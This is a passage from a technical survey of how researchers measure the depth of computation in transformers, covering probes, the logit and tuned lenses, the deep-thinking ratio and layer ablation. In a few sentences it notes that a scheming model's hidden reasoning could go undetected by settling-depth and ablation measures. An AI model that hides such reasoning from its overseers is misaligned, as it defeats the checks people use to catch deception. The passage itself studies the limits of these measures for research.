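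The ceiling on a probe's score matters as well as the floor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares every score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. In one experiment, a transformer combined the results of several studies, and a probe estimated their total precision. On familiar data, the probe explained 64% of the variance, with a floor of 1% and a ceiling of 82%, so it recovered $(0.64-0.01)/(0.82-0.01)$, or 78%, of the available range. On unfamiliar data, it explained only 40%, but the floor was 9% and the ceiling 47%, so it recovered 82%. A fixed threshold of 50% would have counted the quantity as readable only on the familiar data. Garg also reexamined four well-known claims about what language models represent and found that the input text largely explains some of them.

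### Why everything about one word is readable at layer 0

Suppose a network receives each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place assigned to that token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by this vector picks out one column, so a probe whose columns hold the right labels works as a lookup table. It can compute any function of a single token at layer 0, including whether the token is a prime number, before the network has done any computation.

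Real embeddings have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so a linear probe can't reproduce every possible labeling of the vocabulary, but it can still fit arbitrary labels for many tokens. If the embeddings are vectors of 1,920 numbers in general position, it can reproduce any yes-or-no labels for 1,921 tokens. In practice, the linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe already predicted 89% of part-of-speech labels correctly at layer 0 of BERT, and they excluded these cases when calculating the expected layer.

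Testing the probe on tokens that were not in its training data solves this problem. A probe that has only memorized which numbers below 500 are prime will then fail on numbers above 500. If the network itself looks up primes in its fifth layer and represents them all with the same direction, a probe trained on the lower numbers will work on the higher ones from that layer on. Rana applies the same principle by splitting the data by subject, and Sesodia and colleagues do so by splitting it by prompt.

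### Readable but unused

A network can carry information that plays no part in its answers. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews two experiments on this point. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes recover concepts accurately even when those concepts are irrelevant to the task. Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe used to read a property, and the model's predictions often stayed the same. A measure of how much computation a behavior uses should exclude such properties.

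Erasure is a useful check, but its result can mislead in both directions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that standard erasure methods remove what a linear probe can read, which may not be everything the model knows about the concept. In one experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers kept erasing a concept during training and refitted the eraser often. The model still used the concept, through a code linear probes couldn't read. An unchanged answer after erasure may mean the concept was irrelevant or the model had another way to represent it.

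Adding information to a layer gives stronger evidence than removing it. Rana took questions the models had answered wrongly and moved the vector at one layer from the center of the wrong answer to the center of the right one. Late in the network, this corrected 83% to 97% of the answers, compared with 2% to 4% for random moves of the same size. Before the onset, it corrected at most 1%, even though the answer was already partly readable. In Llama-3.2-1B, even much larger moves before the onset corrected no more than 4%.

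*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) runs a similar test on a bridge entity, the intermediate answer in a two-hop question. After fine-tuning on a new fact, a model could state the fact but still answered two-hop questions as if the old one were true. Replacing only the bridge entity's vector with one for the new entity raised the share of correct answers in Qwen2.5 from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting a vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore appears to depend on that vector, so there is some reason to treat the layer at which the bridge entity becomes readable as a step in the computation.

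### Information that fades or changes

The first decodable layer shows only where a score first crosses the threshold. In Gemma-4-12B, the score for identifying individual speech sounds rose from 0.04 at the embedding to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.08 by the last layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to name the input token in several families of language models. They found that accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end. The recovery could mean that the models reconstruct the token's identity, or that they kept it throughout in a form the probes couldn't read.

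An early reading may also be wrong. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT's layers on a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes first labeled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organization, the team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked. For this sentence, a threshold on any confident label would give an earlier layer than a threshold on the correct label.

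Requiring the information to stay readable until the last layer would exclude early guesses, but it would also exclude speech sounds and anything else that a network uses and then discards. Publishing the whole layer-by-layer curve avoids having to choose between these rules, but it leaves no single number to compare. The curve can also fail to show repeated computation. Carlsmith's scheming model has to keep checking whether it is time to act differently. If its decision became readable at layer 10 and stayed readable, the curve would look the same whether the model decided once or decided again in every later layer.

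## The layer at which the model's prediction settles

Settling depth is the layer at which the model's intermediate prediction of the next token first comes within a stated distance of its final prediction. A probe can find a fact in the residual stream well before the fact affects what the model writes, so the layer at which a probe succeeds can differ from the settling depth. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports such a gap in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Probes for an emotion reached their full accuracy at layer 20, but the word for that emotion typically entered the model's top 50 predictions at layer 23.

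### The logit lens

Measuring settling depth requires a way to turn a half-processed vector into a prediction. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final normalization and output map $W_U$ directly to the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The logit lens in effect treats everything the later layers would add to the residual stream as zero. It needs no training, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual output.

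*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top prediction from the first layer onward. In another text, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the next-to-last layer. In a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only in the last layer.

### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

Suppose a network finished its prediction at layer 5 but kept the numbers encoding it in a scrambled order until the last layer, which unscrambled them. The logit lens would produce nonsense at every layer from 5 until the last, and the settling depth would equal the full depth of the network. The scrambling doesn't change the model's behavior, so it should not affect a good measure.

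In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found milder versions of this problem in real models. Later layers may add vectors that are far from zero on average, so skipping those layers gives the output map an input unlike those it normally receives. The way the vectors vary also drifts from layer to layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favored some tokens so strongly that its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

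Their tuned lens corrects for the drift by training a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final distribution, without changing the model. In the 12-layer model from *Darkness Visible*, the top prediction at the eighth layer was correct 17.0% of the time with the logit lens and 24.6% with the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model by erasing one direction at a time from layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions that mattered most to the lens tended to matter most to the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

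The tuned lens is in effect a linear probe whose label is the model's own output, so it can do some of the remaining computation itself. If a vector represents France and the model usually goes on to write "Paris", the lens's matrix can learn to map that vector to "Paris" at a layer before the model has retrieved the capital. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. A measure of computation based on the lens would then underestimate how many layers the model took to reach the answer.

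Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens. It also uses one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, but estimates it from the model's response to small changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes $J_\ell$ as the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on later final-layer vectors. The readout is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, which reduces to the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

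### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced an earlier version of settling depth for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose vectors were closest to the given image's vector and took a vote among their classes. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. If the votes after six layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is 4, because the vote at layer 3 was still "cat".

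Images with a large prediction depth tended to be confusing or mislabeled. Networks learned them later in training and more often misclassified similar images outside the training set. Prediction depths were also largely consistent across training runs and similar architectures, which suggests that they depend on the images as well as the particular network.

Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to Pythia 12B by counting the layers it takes for the model's top prediction to stop changing. They compared this depth with the point in training after which the model's answer to the same question stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but with the logit lens it was negative on two of them. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the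 logit lens. The choice of lens can therefore reverse a conclusion about which examples take more layers.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use settling depth to score a whole chain of thought. For each token $t$ that the model writes, they apply the logit lens at every layer $l$ to get a distribution $p_{t,l}$. They then measure its distance from the last layer's distribution $p_{t,L}$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

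$$D_{t,l}=H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right)-\frac12 H(p_{t,L})-\frac12 H(p_{t,l}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

The next step takes the smallest divergence so far, $\bar D_{t,l}=\min_{j\le l}D_{t,j}$. The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which this running minimum is at most 0.5. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, and the deep-thinking ratio of a text $S$ with $T$ tokens is the share of such tokens:

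$$\text{DTR}(S)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[c_t\ge\lceil 0.85L\rceil\big].$$

In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, a token counts as deep-thinking if the model's prediction of it settles at layer 31 or later. In a sample answer, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while predictions of numbers after an equals sign and of the final answer settled late.

The threshold of 0.5 is quite loose. If the last layer gives one token a probability of 100%, the divergence falls to 0.5 once an earlier layer gives that token about 29%. The prediction then counts as settled even if the earlier layer gives the other 71% to a different token.

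The running minimum has no effect on $c_t$, although Chen and colleagues say that it enforces a strict notion of settling. The running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence, and later divergences don't change $c_t$. Suppose the divergences in a ten-layer network are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The token settles at layer 3, although the divergence is above 0.5 for the next five layers. If the divergence had to stay below 0.5, as in Baldock and colleagues' approach, the settling depth would be 9 and the token would be a deep-thinking token. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that such reversals are possible, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

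### Correlations with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, plus DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The table shows these correlations averaged over the eight variants.

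| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Lowest and highest | Token length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | −0.66 to 0.91 | −0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.16 to 0.97 | −0.54 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.97 | −0.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.98 | −0.55 |

Over all 32 combinations, the mean correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for token length, so longer answers tended to be less accurate. The best measure of the model's confidence had a mean correlation of 0.605. The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in two combinations, both on AIME 2024.

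Each of these correlations is calculated from only five points. If there were no underlying relationship, a correlation beyond ±0.88 would still occur about one time in twenty, and 12 of the 32 results exceed 0.88. Averaging within groups also hides most of the variation between answers. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, studied a similar measure, the layer at which the entropy of the logit-lens prediction first falls below a threshold. Accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the group of answers that settled earliest to 41% in the group that settled latest, but for individual answers the rank correlation between settling depth and correctness was only about 0.15. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer settled later about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

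The result also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, Chen and colleagues got a correlation of 0.87 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare distributions. They attribute the difference to numerical instability in the second measure.

The ratio could correlate reliably with accuracy without measuring computation. Chen and colleagues generate 48 answers, keep the half with the highest ratios and take a majority vote. On AIME 2025, this method was 94.7% accurate when they calculated the ratios from the first 50 tokens of each answer, and 94.0% accurate when they used whole answers, which averaged about 6,400 tokens. A model has done little of its reasoning by the fiftieth token, so the ratio may reflect how good answers tend to begin more than how much computation goes into them.

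The ratio is a share of tokens, so it doesn't measure total work either. One correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 700 deep-thinking tokens. An incorrect answer to the same question had a lower ratio, 13.9%, but about 3,900 deep-thinking tokens, because it was 27,724 tokens long. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort lowered its ratio and improved its accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher effort, and they caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

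### Which tokens settle early

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to compare types of words. They found the earliest layer at which the model's final top-ranked token had reached first place. The approximate averages below are for two 32-layer models.

| Final prediction | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
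| One-token fact | 15 | 20 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

Later tokens of a fact settled at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens settled at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", since the first word makes the rest easy to guess by ruling out most alternatives. The results were similar when each token had to remain the top prediction.

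In multiple-choice questions, the possible answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without a lens. They took a vector from a question with the possible answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia was answering a question with options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one.

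Common words may settle early because early layers predict them by default, not because they need little computation. In Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. If a layer predicted "the" for every text, every "the" would settle by that layer, though later layers might still do a great deal of work to rule out other words. The measure could miss hidden reasoning in the same way. If a scheming model favors the well-behaved answer from an early layer and its later reasoning only confirms that choice, its prediction settles as early as that of a model with the intended goal.

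This pattern also depends on the lens. With the logit lens, most early predictions were rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues consider a failure of that lens. They also checked whether training had biased the tuned lens toward frequent words. When they reduced the influence of "the" on the tuned lens's training by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers.

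A better test varies the difficulty of a question while keeping the possible answers the same. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short stories about families that end just before a word such as "daughter" or "uncle". Working out the word requires combining 2 to 10 relationships. They chose the logit lens because they wanted to know when the answer could be read out, not how later layers would change it.

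In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long stories. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories. The difference was clearest in models that Curth and colleagues trained on the task by adjusting all the weights, particularly the larger ones. Settling depth can therefore increase with difficulty among words of the same type, but the evidence for this in ordinary pretrained models is limited.

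### Changes in confidence and answers that appear late

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, so a prediction can count as unsettled even after the model has found its answer. The remaining layers may only be adjusting the model's confidence. For example, suppose an earlier layer gives one word all the probability, and the last layer divides it equally among that word and three others. The divergence is 0.55, so the token hasn't settled at the earlier layer, even if the model goes on to output that word.

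Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the prediction became more concentrated in the later layers and then spread out again in the last few, perhaps to make the probabilities more accurate. Baldock and colleagues similarly found that reducing the margin by which an image classifier preferred its chosen class moved the prediction depth to the last hidden layers.

*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) shows how much estimates of effective depth can depend on the measure. For Qwen3-Thinking on one type of task, a measure based on the direction of residual-stream vectors gave an effective depth of 40% of the network, while one based on the divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction gave 92%. The paper interprets the gap as a long period of refinement after the model has built the features it needs.

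The output can also lag behind the answer because the answer is in a form that the output map can't yet read. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a language model writing about chess. At layer 28, the Jacobian lens correctly identified the piece that the model was about to name about 94% of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. A settling depth measured with the logit lens would count the layers that convert the answer into a word as layers that choose the piece.

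A model can rank the correct answer first partway through the network and still output something else. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the models that Curth and colleagues tested, ranked the correct relationship first for up to half of the 10-step stories at intermediate layers. By the last layer, that share had fallen to 10%, and the top prediction was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format. When the final prediction was underscores, the settling depth is the depth at which the model settled on the underscores.

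## Removing and skipping layers to find the depth a behavior needs

To find which layers a prediction relies on, researchers use ablation, which means disabling part of the network and checking whether the behavior remains. Settling depth can't show this because it comes from reading the residual stream. Necessary depth is the smallest number of layers, or the deepest layer, that ablation shows a behavior needs.

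### The interventions

Layer $l$ adds a vector to the residual stream $h_l$ at every token position. Researchers can interfere with this in four ways.

- Deleting a layer removes its additions for every prompt and every token, so the next layer receives $h_l$ unchanged.
- Skipping a layer has the same effect during a single run, and the researcher can limit it to some token positions.
- Swapping two neighboring layers runs layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. Both layers still run, but in the wrong order.
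- Overwriting replaces the vector at one position after one layer, usually with an average over many texts that says nothing about the current one.

Deleting or skipping a layer tests whether its computation matters, and swapping layers tests whether their order matters. Overwriting the information at a position tests how far up the network that information is still needed.

### How many layers, or how deep?

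Suppose a ten-layer network still answers a set of questions correctly when only layers 1, 2 and 9 run. It needs three layers, and the deepest of them is layer 9. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of layers in which each depends on the one before it, so neither number measures it. If layers 2 and 9 both use only what layer 1 wrote, the serial depth is two.

Either number also depends on which questions are in the set and how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. If the behavior survives the deletion of a layer, the remaining layers are enough to produce it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the deleted layer may have computed something the behavior needs, or removing it may have given later layers inputs they weren't trained to handle.

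Like settling depth, necessary depth can miss a scheming model's hidden reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer, removing it won't either, so it adds nothing to the measured depth.

### Early deletion experiments and the exception for mathematics

The first experiments suggested that transformers can do without almost any single layer. Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only deleting the first noticeably harmed a model's predictions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbors generally preserved 72% to 95% of the original accuracy, but doing either to the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

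Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. They chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning, which they call healing. Llama-2 models could lose about half their layers, and Qwen models about 20%, before accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to chance. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as any layers were removed.

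Mathematics also stood out in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024), which ran the middle layers of Llama-2-7B side by side. Each of these layers received the same input, and the next layer received the average of their outputs. This runs the same number of layers but removes most of the serial depth, so it comes close to testing depth separately from width. Performance fell steeply on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and gradually on every other benchmark.

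Later studies found that even one layer can be critical. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting a single layer at certain depths severely damaged performance on GSM8K and programming problems, while performance on news summarization was mostly preserved. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes reasoning models that got stuck in loops after losing one or two layers, rechecking options they had already ruled out. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to deletions across more of the network on multiple-choice math questions than on HellaSwag, though deleting an early layer lowered accuracy on the math questions by at most six percentage points.

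These results could mean that mathematics needs more depth, or only that a single error is more likely to make the answer wrong. If a deletion causes an error in 2% of steps, a 100-step solution has a 13% chance of containing no errors. But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The pruned models in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also did worse at basic arithmetic when they didn't have to write out any steps. And when Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning on MMLU, it tolerated deletions about as well as when it didn't.

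### What a skipped layer changes

Deleting a layer shows whether the network needs it, but not what the network uses it for. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured how skipping one layer changes what later layers compute. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with 10 random GSM8K problems.

They first run a prompt normally and record the residual stream $h$. Then they run it again without layer $s$ and record the altered stream $\bar h$. For each later layer $l$, they calculate how much its contribution has changed, relative to its original size:

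$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means that the change in this vector is as large as the original vector. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases where a deep computation needs it.

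Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but depend little on one another, so their computation seems more parallel than serial.

A second version of the test measures a layer's effect on future tokens only. The researchers choose a position in the text, skip the layer there and at all earlier positions, and measure changes at later positions. If a late layer computed a subtotal that the model reused a few words later, skipping that layer should change the results at those later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of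 the next token and doesn't compute intermediate results for reuse.

At about the same point, near the middle of the network, layers also shift from tending to cancel part of the residual stream to tending to reinforce what is already there. Their contributions become smaller relative to the stream as well. Some of this shrinkage is expected even if the layers keep doing the same thing, because the stream grows as each layer adds to it.

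The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did the smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers worked largely independently, and information from earlier tokens began to come together only around layer 40, much of it through a single layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the skipping test on 26 models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Late layers had weak effects in most of them, but in the ESM3 family the weakest effects were in the first half.

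### Residual erasure

If a model solved a three-step sum one step after another, it would need the numbers for the last step in later layers than those for the first. Csordás and colleagues look for this delay with a method they call residual erasure. They replace the residual vector at one position and layer with that layer's average over many GSM8K problems and positions, and record the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. Repeating this at every position and layer shows how deep into the network the model still relies on each token.

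On a basic arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B relied on all the tokens until about the middle of the network and then on none of them. The numbers needed for later steps did not matter for more layers than the numbers needed for earlier steps. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but there was again no sign that the second half of the network did useful computation on the question. Qwen 3 models relied on the tokens for more layers, but the number of layers did not increase with the number of steps.

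Once attention has copied a number to the position where the answer will appear, erasing the original has no effect, even if the model is still calculating with the copy. The drop halfway up the network therefore shows when information has finished moving between positions, but calculation at the last position could continue in later layers.

### The depth score

To compare many problems at once, Csordás and colleagues summarize the skipping test in one number. Let $e_l$ be the importance of layer $l$, such as the average effect of skipping it on later layers at later tokens. The depth score is the mean layer number weighted by importance:

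$$d=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}.$$

In a four-layer network with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the depth score is $(4+6+6+4)/10=2$. If a harder problem reversed the importances, the score would rise to 3.

The researchers calculated the score for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. The score did not increase with difficulty or number of hops in either the Llama or the Qwen models. This differs from the result from the deep-thinking ratio, in which calculated numbers settle later than ordinary words.

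The depth score is limited as a measure of computation because it gives the location of the important layers but not their number. In an 80-layer network, the score is 40.5 whether all the layers matter equally or only layers 40 and 41 do. A hard problem could therefore use far more layers than an easy one and get the same score, if the extra layers were spread evenly on both sides of the middle. The version based on later tokens also misses any deep computation that affects only the current prediction.

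### Networks trained from scratch

A fixed depth of processing could result from the transformer architecture or from the way developers train language models. To investigate, Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 244 million parameters on arithmetic problems. Some were standard transformers, and others used MoEUT, which Csordás, Irie and colleagues introduced in *MoEUT* (2024). The MoEUT architecture shares weights between layers, so an operation learned for an early layer is also available in a later one. To make up for the parameters lost by sharing, it has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts.

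They trained some networks of each type to predict the whole text, including the question, and others to predict only the answer. Residual erasure showed that, unlike the pretrained language models, all these networks used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when it was trained to predict only the answer.

Standard transformers trained on whole texts made little use of the second half of their layers, as the large language models did. Those trained only on answers used significantly more layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting the questions, which are mostly random, takes up capacity the network could otherwise use for calculation. On problems longer than those in training, training only on answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and the standard transformer's from 41% to 48%.

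The results suggest that training can make the depth a transformer uses depend on the problem, but the evidence is weak because the researchers judged depth by eye from four examples, one of which every network got wrong. Changing an existing model in this way seems harder. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps appeared to make its later layers more important, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer.

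### Thresholds for effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned several of these observations into numbers that they could compare between models. They define effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where contributions change from canceling the residual stream to reinforcing it, based on the sign of their cosine similarity;
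- the layer where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens of the two predictions first exceeds 0.3.

They applied these definitions to Qwen2.5 models on three tasks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. The table shows the effective depth of a 64-layer model and a 28-layer one.

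| Model | Definition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Change of sign | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| | Divergence | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Change of sign | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| | Divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| | Top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

For the larger model, the effective depth changes by at most 3 layers between tasks but by as many as 18 between definitions. The smaller model's effective depth of 1 on GSM8K is presumably an artifact, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. They conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks. They also find that models trained to write long chains of thought use no more of their depth than the models they were trained from, so the improvement in reasoning probably comes from the extra text.

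None of the three definitions involves removing anything. The two based on the logit lens are forms of settling depth, so they share its weaknesses. Hu and colleagues also repeated the skipping and erasure tests, which again showed that the second half of the network had much less influence.

### Why a 64-layer model can score 1.3

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for a measure of how much the residual stream differs from layer to layer. For each pair of layers, they calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 from the vectors for 10,000 passages of text. Their formula is equivalent to dividing 1 by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself:

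$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\text{sim}(l,m)}.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when every layer leaves the stream in the same state, to $L$, when every layer leaves it in a completely different state. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and scores 1.34, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it wastes nearly all of them.

The low score mostly reflects the way the residual stream accumulates. Suppose every layer adds a vector that is unrelated to all the others and varies by the same amount. The stream after layer 60 still contains everything from the first 30 layers, so the two states have a similarity of 30/60, or one half. In general, the similarity between the states after layers $l$ and $m$ is $l/m$ when $l$ is the smaller. The double sum is then $L(L+1)/2$, and

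$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always less than 2. A 64-layer network in which every layer does something new would score 1.97. Gahtan and colleagues also measured networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and their scores were in the same low range as those of trained models.

Fifteen of the 16 models scored below the value for unrelated additions, and Gemma-3-12B did too once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for unusually large activations. They attribute the difference between 1.97 and 1.34 largely to correlated updates, meaning that different layers add similar vectors. They explicitly reject the interpretation that the remaining layers are idle. Ten layers that each move the stream a little in the same direction may all be doing necessary work.

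### Do other layers compensate?

Ablation could underestimate a layer's importance if other layers make up for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models. This self-repair was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overcorrected.

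One cause they identified is the rescaling of the residual stream before the output map. If removing a head shortens the residual vector, the rescaling enlarges what is left. Another cause is a small set of later neurons that normally counteract part of the head's contribution and stop when the head is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of counterweight explains self-repair in general. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. If a component switched on only in response to damage, its contribution would stay level and then rise after the signal had weakened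 enough. Instead, most followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

with a slope $\gamma_r$ that already applied in the undamaged model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal.

Suppose a neuron adds 6 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Their net effect is 4 points, so deleting the first neuron lowers the score by 4 points instead of 6. The network seems to have repaired 2 points of damage, although nothing new has switched on. The 4-point drop correctly measures how much the answer depends on the first neuron, but it understates how much work the two neurons do together. Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons, attention heads and similar small components, so it is an open question whether the same rule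 holds for entire layers.

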